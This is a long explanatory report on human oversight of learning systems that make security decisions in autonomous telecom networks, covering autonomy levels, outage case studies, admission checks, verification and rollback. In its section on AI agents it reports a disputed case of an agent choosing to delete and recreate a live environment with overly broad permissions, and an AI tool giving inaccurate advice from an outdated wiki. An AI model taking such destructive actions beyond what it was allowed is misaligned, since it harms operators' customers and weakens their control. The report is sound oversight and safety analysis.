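# Oversight of AI Security Decisions in Self-Managing Networks: Audit Trails, Human Override, Recovery and Resistance to Attack

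## What do learning systems decide in a self-managing network?

A self-managing network is a communications network in which software does much of the work that engineers once did by hand, such as collecting measurements from the equipment, working out what has gone wrong, and choosing and applying a remedy. Telecommunications companies usually call it an autonomous network. The definition in *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, covers network and software platforms that sense their environment, learn from it and adapt "with little or no human input". The software increasingly includes trained models, some of which take part in security decisions by flagging hostile traffic, identifying devices that an intruder may control, and proposing or carrying out changes to contain the damage. Oversight means the arrangements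 that let people check, stop and reverse these decisions, and reconstruct them afterwards.

For example, a company might have a few hundred branch offices, each with a router that connects staff computers, telephones and payment terminals to head office. One night, a trained model might flag one of these routers as compromised, meaning that an intruder probably controls it, and propose isolating it by blocking all its traffic except a connection for the repair team. Isolation would keep any intruder out of head office, but the branch would open the next morning without telephones or card payments, even if the flag was wrong.

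A learning component is any trained model that makes or recommends a network decision, from a small classifier to a large language model. The operator is whoever runs the network, whether a company's own engineers or a telecom provider it has hired.

### Configuration and monitoring

A router's configuration is the settings that determine which neighbours it exchanges routes with, which traffic it blocks and who may log in. Engineers now rarely type these settings in at the device and instead work through the management plane, the interfaces and connections for configuring and monitoring devices, as distinct from those that carry users' traffic. Telemetry is the logs, counters, alarms and traces that devices send back, from which people or software infer the network's state.

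Networks use several generations of protocol side by side to monitor and configure devices. The Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which dates from the late 1980s, lets a central manager read values from a device, set some of them and receive unprompted alerts. NETCONF, a later protocol for changing configurations, relies on YANG, a language for describing a device's settings and their allowed values. A newer interface, gNMI, handles configuration and also streams telemetry continuously, so the manager doesn't have to keep requesting it. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this to a model in which each part of a network has observables that software can read and actuators that software can change, with a learning component between the two.

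Evidence that the branch router has been compromised arrives over the management plane. It might be a login from an unfamiliar address or connections to a server the router has never contacted. Some of this evidence comes from the router itself, which the intruder may control. The command to isolate the router also travels over the management plane. A carelessly written command can cut the management connection as well, and then somebody has to drive to the branch to undo it.

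Software has been changing device settings on its own for decades. Zhang and colleagues describe an early NASA system that polled devices over SNMP, compared the results with written rules and adjusted selected parameters. An engineer could read those rules and predict the outcome, which is much harder with a trained model. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that a trained model's decisions depend on patterns learned in training and on current conditions, and that the network keeps changing.

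### The closed loop

Open-loop automation runs a fixed sequence of steps and stops, as when a nightly script pushes the same filter list to every router. In a closed loop, software observes the network, decides, acts and observes the result without waiting for a person. Closed loops usually follow a template from research on self-managing computer systems called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. One turn of the loop for the branch router runs as follows.

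1. **Monitor.** The software collects the router's login records, traffic counters and current configuration, and puts them into a common format.
2. **Analyse.** A learning component compares them with what it learned from earlier data and produces a finding, here "probably compromised". Other software may look for an innocent explanation, such as scheduled maintenance.
3. **Plan.** The software chooses a response (raise an alarm, block one connection, isolate the router) and works out the commands.
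4. **Execute.** A controller sends the commands over the management plane, provided they pass whatever fixed tests the operator has put in their way.

Then monitoring starts again. Did the suspicious connections stop, and did anything else stop with them?

All four steps draw on the shared knowledge, which consists of the map of the network, the inventory of devices, the operator's policies and the history of past incidents. An error there affects every step. For example, if the inventory still lists a backup router that somebody removed from the branch last year, the planning step will treat isolation as a minor inconvenience when it would cause a complete outage.

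ETSI's 2026 study adds a second loop on top of this one. The ordinary loop, which it calls reactive, handles problems that its designers foresaw. The second, proactive loop redesigns the reactive loop when new knowledge shows it to be inadequate. In ETSI's example, a user reports stuttering video. If measurements on a particular path have crossed a known limit, the reactive loop applies a prepared remedy. If every measurement looks normal, no prepared remedy fits, so the proactive loop has to infer possible causes and change how the reactive loop decides and acts.

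This is a significant change for oversight, because if an engineer reviews the isolation rules in March, the proactive loop may have replaced them by June. ETSI acknowledges the trade-off, describing automation as predictable and autonomy as "adaptive but less predictable". However, the two-loop design is a proposal in a type of ETSI document that sets no binding requirements, and it includes no measurements of how such a system behaves.

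### Three kinds of learning component

A *classifier* takes in measurements and outputs a label or a score. The measurements might be packet sizes, timing and destination for a network flow, or logins, configuration changes and traffic volumes for a device. The calculation typically takes milliseconds or less, so a classifier can keep up with live traffic. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, an ETSI white paper (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), puts such classifiers at the centre of what it calls self-protection, in which anomaly detection picks out unusual patterns and the security system can then adjust policies and apply countermeasures automatically.

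A classifier's score changes nothing until somebody decides what should happen above a given threshold, and ordinary arithmetic makes that choice harder than it sounds. Take an operator with 5,000 routers that scores each one every hour, using a classifier that wrongly flags a healthy router once in 10,000 scores. That sounds excellent. It comes to 120,000 scores and 12 false flags a day. If a real compromise happens once a month, the operator sees about 360 false flags for each true one, and a rule that isolated every flagged router would cut off a dozen healthy branches daily. (The figures are invented, but the shape of the problem is general wherever real intrusions are rare.)

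A *control policy*, usually trained by reinforcement learning, observes a state *s* of the network, such as the load on each link, and selects an action *a*. The network then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward *r*. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Belter and Głąbowski list routing, resource sharing and control of access to the network among the applications. Once trained, a policy can act within milliseconds. Each action also changes the situation that the next action has to deal with, so mistakes can compound in a way that a single wrong label does not. Training optimises only what the reward measures, so a policy that earns reward for stopping intrusions and loses none for outages will learn to isolate routers even when this causes outages.

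A *language-model agent* is a large language model that can query tools and propose or carry out actions in several steps. Its inputs are mostly text: alarms, log entries, trouble tickets, manuals and engineers' questions. Zhang and colleagues list diagnoses, operating procedures and candidate configuration changes among its outputs. An agent needs seconds or minutes because it may run several queries in sequence before writing its proposal, but it can use a wider range of information than the classifier. For example, it can link the odd login on the branch router to a contractor's visit recorded in a ticketing system, which the classifier does not read.

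A single incident can involve all of them. The classifier flags the router, an agent gathers the evidence and drafts the isolation commands, and a control policy moves traffic from neighbouring sites onto other links once the router is isolated.

### Advising, asking and acting alone

How much a learning component can work out and how much it may do are separate matters. Zhang and colleagues grade the second on a five-step scale of delegation:

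- At C0, people select and approve every substantive action, and the software only informs or assists.
- At C1, software proposes an action and a person must approve it.
- At C2, software handles routine cases alone within set limits and passes unusual or risky ones to a person.
- At C3, software acts across a broader scope without approval for each action, still under explicit constraints.
- C4 is a network that governs itself within a declared range of conditions, under high-level human goals.

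For the router, at C0 an engineer receives an alert and decides what to do. At C1 the software prepares the isolation commands, and the engineer clicks to run them. At C2 the operator might let the software isolate a guest Wi-Fi access point by itself but require a person to decide about any router that serves a whole branch. At C3 the software isolates the branch router too and notifies the engineer afterwards.

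The scale is useful because a system's sophistication is a poor guide to its authority. Zhang and colleagues place Google's B4, a controller that distributes traffic by explicit optimisation, at C2. An assistant built on a language model draws on far richer knowledge and converses in plain language, but stays at C0 or C1 in their scoring because the authority to commit a change remains outside the model. They also argue that verification and rollback (a return to an earlier recorded state) limit the risk of delegating more authority but cannot make up for a component that decides badly. This is a design argument, but it is hard to disagree with, since reconnecting a branch that was wrongly isolated does not recover the sales it lost while offline.

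### The autonomy levels

The industry mostly uses a different scale, defined by TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. It has six levels of network autonomy, from 0 to 5. ETSI's 2026 study has no numbered levels of its own and refers to TM Forum's. ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024) sets out a closely related scheme, which divides the work into five groups of tasks and shows who performs each. 3GPP, the partnership that standardises mobile networks, wrote that specification.

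| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Setting and interpreting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2, preliminary | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, intermediate | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, advanced | System | System | System | System | Shared |
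| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

*Autonomous networks*, a TM Forum benchmark report (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), draws the important line in the same place. It describes Level 3 as machines that help people decide and still rely on human oversight, and Level 4 as a shift to "true autonomous decision-making". Up to Level 2, then, a person decides whether to isolate the branch router, while at Level 4 the system decides.

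Level 3 is less clear. The specification leaves the pattern of collaboration open because it depends on the scenario, so "shared" could mean, for example, that an engineer approves every isolation, or that software isolates small sites and asks about large ones. An operator's statement that it runs at Level 3 doesn't reveal which arrangement it uses. At every level, the specification gives a decision reviewed by a person the highest authority when it conflicts with one generated by the system. But this rule only helps once a person has reviewed the decision, and at Level 4 the router may be offline for an hour before that happens.

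A level also applies to a particular job rather than a whole network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) cites the applicability row of TM Forum's scheme, which lists "select scenarios" for Level 4 and "all scenarios" only for Level 5. A scenario is one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. An operator can be at Level 4 in radio fault management and at Level 2 in security.

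### When decisions come too fast to review

Mobile networks are the clearest example of how speed affects human review. O-RAN is an open architecture for the radio part of a mobile network, in which applications from different suppliers can steer the equipment through two controllers. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), a survey of the architecture, puts the timescale of the near-real-time controller at 10 milliseconds to 1 second and that of the non-real-time controller at anything longer than 1 second. Applications on the near-real-time controller are called xApps, and those on the non-real-time controller are called rApps. Belter and Głąbowski say the non-real-time controller also handles longer-term optimisation, policies and the training and management of models.

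Nobody can approve individual actions at the faster of these speeds. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds takes 864,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing one day's actions would take 7,200 hours, or 900 eight-hour shifts, and every approval would come far too late. People can still set the xApp's limits, test it beforehand, watch aggregate results and switch it off. The slower controller allows more time for review, but "longer than 1 second" covers both two seconds and two hours, and an engineer can review actions only at the slow end of that range.

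Speed also hides interactions between xApps. xApps from different suppliers may adjust the same settings for different goals, such as throughput and energy saving, and each may work correctly by its own measure while the network's performance gets worse. According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing remedies mostly follow fixed rules, and some roll settings back only after performance has fallen. A reviewer who checked each xApp separately could approve them all and miss the problem.

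Radio conditions change in milliseconds, so a radio controller that waited for a person would be useless. The same argument does not apply to the branch router. The operator may have minutes or hours to respond to an intrusion, or the intrusion may spread to head office before the engineer on call can act. Whether there is time for approval depends on the attack and on staffing, so the case for isolating without approval needs its own evidence about how fast intruders move and how often the flag is wrong.

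### How far operators had gone by late 2026

Surveys of network autonomy disagree so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. In TM Forum's March 2026 survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, and TM Forum placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports those figures alongside an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators report Level 4. Companies assessed themselves for many of these figures, and TM Forum itself found its scoring tool excessively subjective.

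Audited claims are better supported but much narrower. TM Forum now runs a service that independently checks operators' self-assessments. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* names TDC Net, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, as the first to obtain a formal Level 4 validation, for saving energy in its radio network. Telecoms Tech News reports 40 validations across 17 operators by June 2026. One went to Australia's NBN Co, again with Ericsson, for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. Ericsson describes an AI agent that predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix with automatic rollback, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". This is more authority than Zhang and colleagues found in language-model assistants, probably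 because the agent's task is so narrow.

Operators also use autonomous systems in live networks outside the audited scenarios. T-Mobile's chief technology officer said the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, to keep customers connected while more than a million lost power. China Mobile credits Level 4 operation with cutting its back-office maintenance workforce by more than 30%. Both are the operators' own accounts. Telkomsel's figures, which include a 12.6% reduction in lost wireless traffic, come from a trial in eastern Indonesia.

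Other announcements describe intentions. Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra are working towards systems that plan, validate and execute changes safely, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026). *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (Poulos, 2026) reports that TM Forum's leaders said at an industry event in November that Asian operators were setting the pace. The consultancy Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* gives this some support, since it finds that the vast majority of publicly shared validations come from Asia. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, writes that agents in general are currently deployed to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that execution without human intervention is the longer-term ambition.

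The validated scenarios in these accounts concern energy saving, fault management, core network stability and the weather. None involves a security decision, such as cutting off a device because an intruder may control it. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, and a suspected compromise of a branch router is a clear exception. In most networks in late 2026, a person would probably still decide that case, so there is little public evidence of what happens when a system decides alone.

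### Who answers for the decision

If the software isolates the router and the flag was wrong, at least three parties contributed to the mistake. The operator chose the threshold, gave the software permission to act and holds the credentials that the change required. The vendor of the management software wrote the code that turned "isolate" into specific commands. The model supplier, which may be a different company, trained the model and may have updated it recently.

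ETSI's table of levels is little help here, because its only actors are "human" and "telecom system". Legal duties aside, the most defensible starting point is that the operator is responsible to the branch, since only the operator decided to let this model isolate this router. The operator can then hold the vendor responsible if the commands also cut the management connection, or the model supplier if an update doubled the number of false flags. In either case it must show which component failed, which will be difficult if it kept only the line "router isolated, 02:14".

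## What have outages of automated networks shown about oversight?

The best public evidence on how oversight fails comes from large outages that intruders did not cause. Four are unusually well documented: Facebook's in October 2021, the Canadian telecom operator Rogers's in July 2022, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services's (AWS) in October 2025, and the network company Cloudflare's in November 2025. Facebook, AWS and Cloudflare wrote their own accounts. They know most about what happened, but they also have reasons to present it favorably. Consultants wrote the account of the Rogers outage for the Canadian regulator. No learning component made the decisions that caused these outages, but an order to isolate a branch router would pass through the same kind of systems.

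### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private fibre network, the backbone. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, somebody issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, and it took down every backbone connection. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands. The tool was an admission check, a fixed, non-learned test that a proposed action must pass before it reaches a device. According to Facebook (2021), a bug in the tool let the command through. A company spokesman told the magazine Communications of the ACM that Facebook had nothing to add, so outsiders know little more about the bug.

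An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate names into numerical addresses, announce their location to the rest of the internet. A server that loses contact with the data centres withdraws its announcement, on the assumption that its own connection is at fault. This is sensible when one site fails, but on 4 October every site lost contact at once. All the servers withdrew their announcements, so the rest of the internet could not reach them even though they were still working. A rule for branch routers could fail in the same way. If software isolated any router whose telemetry stopped, a fault at head office could stop telemetry from all the routers and cause the software to cut off every branch.

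Facebook's engineers could not repair the damage remotely because both the normal connection to the equipment and the out-of-band connection, a separate route kept for emergencies, were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even on site. The monitoring company ThousandEyes put the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook still defends the security measures that delayed the repair, arguing that better everyday protection justifies a slower recovery from a rare accident.

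### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic over one core network. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up the configuration of some routers at the edge of the core deleted a filter that limited the routing information these routers passed on. The core routers received more than their memory could hold, and by 4:58 they had stopped processing traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach the emergency number. Service returned gradually until 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after the crash.

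How this change was approved matters most for oversight. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) explains that the deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase as high risk, but its risk algorithm gave weight to earlier successes and rated the sixth phase as low risk after several phases went smoothly. The low rating meant the change did not require extra scrutiny, senior approval or laboratory testing. A separate audit of the change also missed the error.

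The algorithm's inference was poor because the earlier phases had changed different things. Operators will be tempted to reason the same way about learning components. If a model has correctly isolated two hundred guest Wi-Fi access points, that is weak evidence that it can be trusted with a router that serves a whole branch.

Xona Partners say that a limit on how much routing data each core router accepted could have prevented the failure, but Rogers had not configured one.

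Recovery was slow because the management network ran over the core that had just failed. Remote staff lost access to the equipment and the use of their phones, which were on Rogers' service, so the company had to send out SIM cards from competing operators. Without the error logs from the failed routers, engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so it was unclear which one to reverse. Technicians concentrated first on the core routers rather than the ones flooding them. Rogers had not switched on automatic rollback, which restores the old configuration if an engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Xona Partners are unsure that it would have helped.

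### AWS, October 2025

The AWS failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, without any person issuing a faulty command. Software keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A "Planner" regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list, and three independent "Enactors" apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events in detail.

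1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, started applying it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of those.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for the main DynamoDB address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come back into force.

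This left the main address with an empty record, and the leftover inconsistency stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to fix it by hand. The check was correct when the Enactor made it but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. The same could happen at the branch if software confirmed that a backup connection was working, but the connection then failed while the isolation commands waited in a queue.

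The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified DNS as the source within 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools also depended on DynamoDB, and repairing the key ones took until 1:15 a.m. They restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 that afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, because other automated systems were slow to recover. The system that manages physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once, which took so long that the new contacts expired before it finished. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively.

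A later part of the incident closely resembles the mistaken isolation of a router. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across servers and remove any server that fails a health check. New servers were going into use before their network settings had arrived, so some health checks failed although the equipment was healthy. The software removed working capacity, put it back when the next check passed, and removed it again. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy capacity returned. This override (an authorised person refusing, stopping, pausing or reversing an automated decision) worked, but it came almost three hours after monitoring had detected the problem.

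After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. An operator could similarly limit isolations, for example to three branches an hour unless a person approves more.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's case is the closest to this report's subject because it involved a trained model. The company's network sits in front of its customers' websites, delivering pages and filtering hostile traffic. One of its classifiers scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The classifier depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because bot operators change tactics quickly.

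At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began returning duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that handles traffic had reserved memory for at most 200, so it crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

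The program crashed because it had no safe response to a malformed file, not because the model misclassified traffic. An older version of the traffic software did not crash, but its classifier produced no valid scores and every request received a zero. Customers with rules against bots would then have blocked large numbers of real visitors, because the rules treated the zero as a real score. An operator that isolates routers based on a score needs a distinct output for "no finding", or a broken classifier could take healthy branches offline.

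Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically reversed the release if something went wrong. Configuration files skipped these safeguards and reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare had also checked its own generated file less strictly than it would check a file from a customer.

Cloudflare's engineers took a long time to diagnose the outage because it looked like an attack. Only part of the database had received the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down. The engineers suspected a flood of hostile traffic and spent about an hour and a half on the wrong symptoms. At Rogers, too, the chief technology officer had warned competitors early on about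 possible cyberattacks. An automated security component that had learned to recognise attacks might also mistake an outage for an attack and isolate equipment that the engineers needed.

Engineers stopped the production of new files and manually restored an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Everything was normal by 17:06. Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but its timeline implies about three hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for avoiding a repeat, acknowledges that security controls kept staff from tools they needed and that some internal systems depended on the ones that had failed. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that was down.

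On 5 December a second configuration change, meant to protect customers from a newly found software flaw, took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Both changes were security updates that Cloudflare sent out quickly to stay ahead of attackers. Cloudflare itself concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary", although there is a serious case for speed.

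By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback, and its software now keeps the previous file if it cannot read a new one. The company had also built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. It reasonably predicts from the design that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

### Have AI agents caused outages?

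As of early December 2026, no operator appears to have publicly attributed a network outage to a change that an AI agent made on its own. Amazon came closest in March 2026, when it stated that one of several recent failures of its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the failures involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the phrase was deleted before a meeting. Even by Amazon's account, having an engineer make the change did not prevent the failure, because the engineer trusted the tool's advice.

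Amazon disputes the reported cause of an earlier outage. Reuters relayed another Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that AWS engineers had let an agent called Kiro make changes in December 2025. The agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon confirms that one cost-tracking service failed in one region but blames "misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts could be partly right, since excessive permissions would let an agent do damage, but Amazon's statement does not mention a deletion. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

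No one showed that AI caused the cluster of outages in November 2026, which hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary blamed superintelligence. But the failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), and the administration said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that there had been an attack. AI may have contributed indirectly. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes how technical teams rushed to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and how some of the patches caused new failures.

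### Which safeguards failed

| Outage | Pre-change check | Staged rollout | Independent access | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, over 7 hours | A bug in the audit tool let the command through | One command disconnected the whole backbone | Normal and emergency connections both failed | Engineers had to restart systems on site |
| Rogers, about 26 hours | A low risk rating removed the laboratory test, and the audit missed the error | The upgrade had phases, but one phase could crash the whole core | The management network depended on the failed core | Automatic rollback was off, and staff did not know which change to reverse |
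| AWS, about 14.5 hours | The check was out of date when the software acted | The old plan took effect at once for the region's main address | Key internal tools failed for about an hour and a half | The automation could not repair the record, so engineers did |
| Cloudflare, about 3 hours for most traffic | Nothing rejected the oversized file safely | Configuration skipped the stages used for software | Security controls and shared dependencies slowed staff | Engineers restored an earlier file by hand |

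The safeguards often failed together because they shared a dependency. At Rogers, for instance, the fault also removed the means of repairing it. An operator that counts its safeguards as independent will therefore overestimate its protection, unless it has tested them with the main network switched off.

These cases do not show how often the safeguards worked. AWS commits to a public summary when a failure has broad and significant impact, so a bad change that a check stopped would normally go unreported. Facebook's audit tool may have blocked hundreds of dangerous commands before October 2021, or none. A tool that stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful commands and a tool that stops one out of two would each produce a single public failure. An operator could show the difference by publishing how many changes its checks examined, how many they blocked, and how many of those blocks were mistaken.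 Cloudflare provides some of this data, reporting more than 50 staged deployments of one system in a single week but not how many its monitoring stopped.

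## What should be checked before a machine's decision takes effect?

A learning component can write commands without having the power to run them. In the branch router case, a language-model agent could draft the isolation commands and pass them to a separate program, the only one with the credentials to change routers. That program applies the admission checks, then sends or refuses the commands. Zhang and colleagues build their proposed architecture around this separation.

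A reference monitor is a program that checks requests before they take effect. It must run on every request, resist tampering and be small enough for people to reason about. A short program of fixed rules can meet the last condition, unlike a large language model.

Even a model trained to avoid unsafe actions needs its decisions checked independently. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a learned policy for defending factory networks. The policy loses reward for unsafe actions during training, but a separate "safety shield" still checks every action before it runs. If an action fails the check, the system does something harmless instead, such as keeping the current settings. In a simulation of 1,000 attack episodes, attackers reached the physical process in 3.3% of cases against the learned policy, 7.1% against fixed threshold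 rules and 24.7% against static defences. Every strategy obeyed the same safety constraints, so these figures measure the effect of the policy, not how much harm the shield prevented.

### Fixed lists and limits

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) sets out a detailed list of checks for language-model systems that repair faults on network devices without approval for each action. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It comes from individuals at the vendor Arrcus, has no IETF consensus behind it, and was due to expire in September 2026. It states requirements but reports no tests of them.

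The main checks work as follows.

- Developers write a registry of every action that the software can perform, and the operator selects the ones it allows. A block list overrides both. The software discards any proposal outside the registry, so the model cannot invent a new kind of action.
- The software may never touch management interfaces or loopback interfaces, the virtual interfaces that often serve as a router's management address. It recognises them by name and from the operator's own list.
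- Each action must name a single target, such as one interface, and its values must fall within a safe range. For OSPF, a routing protocol that prefers low-cost paths, the range for a link's cost is 1 to 65,534. The value 65,535 has a special meaning, so it should need a person's approval.
- By default, the software may take 5 actions an hour overall and 3 per target a day, of which only 1 may be irreversible. Operators should not raise these limits above 20, 5 and 2.
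- Every action has a risk level of low, medium or high. By default, high-risk actions wait for a person.
- The software takes no action while routers are recalculating their routes after a disturbance, because a change at that moment could make the instability worse. Two critical routing alarms in the same round of measurements trigger this pause.

If a check itself fails, the software must block the action. For example, if it cannot read the record of recent actions, it must treat the limit as reached. Automatic repair is off by default, and an operator has to change two settings to turn it on.

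These defaults are sensible for one device but leave gaps across a network. Each agent acts only on the device it runs on or is assigned to, so the hourly limit applies to each device separately. An operator with 5,000 routers could see 25,000 actions an hour without any agent exceeding its limit, and would need a separate cap for the whole network. An intruder who can disrupt two routing sessions may also be able to keep the agent idle by triggering the pause during route recalculation.

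A bigger problem for security use is that the draft forbids changes needed to respond to an attack. The agent may not change routing policy, access control lists (which determine the traffic a device lets through) or authentication settings (which determine who can log in). An agent that followed the draft could not isolate the branch router in the usual way, by installing an access list that blocks everything except the repair team's connection. It also could not respond to a stolen password, because that requires changing authentication.

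The bans make sense for fault repair, where a bad access list could lock the engineers out. An operator that wanted automatic isolation could add a narrow exception, such as a pre-written access list that always allows the repair connection and cannot be edited by the model. The operator would also have to apply the list from outside the branch, for example at the head-office end of the link, because an intruder who controls the router may also control any agent running on it. The draft also forbids this, since its agents may not change remote devices.

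### Verifying the effect on traffic

A correctly formed command can still send traffic to the wrong place. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, defines four properties that software can test on a model of the network before a change goes live. In the survey's notation, Pathₓ(s, c) is the path that traffic of class c takes from a source s when the network is in state x.

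- Reachability, Reachₓ(s, t, c), means that this path ends at the destination t without a drop or a loop.
- Isolation, Isolateₓ(s, t, c), is the opposite: the traffic does not reach t.
- Waypointing, Waypointₓ(s, t, w, c), means that the traffic reaches t and passes through a required point w, such as a firewall.
- Loop freedom means that the path never visits the same device twice.

For the branch, the operator could require that staff computers cannot reach head office, that the repair team can reach the router, and that the repair traffic passes through a firewall. Tools for checking such requirements predate language models. For example, Batfish builds a model of the network from proposed configuration files, and VeriFlow sits between a controller and its devices and blocks rules that would break a stated property.

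The properties also have to hold at every moment during the change. Bilal and colleagues write this as I(xₜ) = 1 for all t from 0 to T, where I combines the required properties and T is the end of the rollout. Suppose the isolation commands reach the router one at a time over its normal connection. If "block everything" takes effect before "permit the repair team", the connection drops and the second command never arrives, so the router never reaches the final configuration, which would have passed verification. Sending the permit rule first keeps the connection open.

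Larger changes, such as a new filter at every branch, also need a staged rollout. A change to a single router can't be staged across devices, but the software can still start with a weaker action, such as blocking only the suspicious connection.

Verification can also expose an unclear instruction. "Isolate the branch router" does not specify whether the branch's telephones may still call the emergency services. A configuration that permits those calls and one that blocks them could both pass the three tests above. Bilal and colleagues propose that whenever two candidate changes pass all the checks but send some traffic along different paths, the agent must ask a person which is right. The rule is useful because software can detect when it applies without judging how confident the model is.

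These checks depend on an accurate model of the network, including an up-to-date inventory. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the checker may have bugs and devices may not carry out commands. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) describe a case of the last problem on a small 5G testbed. They capped the radio capacity for each group of users, but in a busy run usage exceeded the cap in 39% of readings because the radio software treated it as a weighting instead of a hard limit. No check on the command would have revealed this, so the software that issues commands also has to measure the network afterwards.

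### Rolling back after a fresh measurement

Smith and Pai require the following sequence for every repair.

1. The software saves the target's current state. If it cannot, it does not act.
2. It applies the change.
3. It collects new telemetry from the target and runs the anomaly detector again. It must not use stored readings, and it must ignore the timers that normally suppress repeated alarms, since either could hide a problem that is still there.
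4. If the target has not improved, or has got worse, the software restores the saved state and alerts a person.

Checking the network after a change, and undoing the change if the network gets worse, works well for an ordinary fault, where success means that the service recovers. Isolation is different because it is supposed to stop the service. When the software isolates a branch router, the suspicious connections disappear whether or not there was an intruder, so their disappearance can't show that the decision was right. The branch's telephones and payment terminals also go offline, which the detector could classify as a deterioration. Rollback would then reconnect any intruder.

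An operator would need to write different tests for containment. The software could check that the repair connection still works, that no other branch has lost service and that only the intended traffic has stopped. Failing any of these checks would justify a rollback or a call to an engineer, but the expected loss of service at the contained branch would not.

Restoring an old configuration does not reverse every action. Belter and Głąbowski suggest that software should classify actions by reversibility before it runs them and prepare a compensating action for any that it cannot directly reverse. They give the example of moving a running service to another machine.

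### A governor that limits the strength of the response

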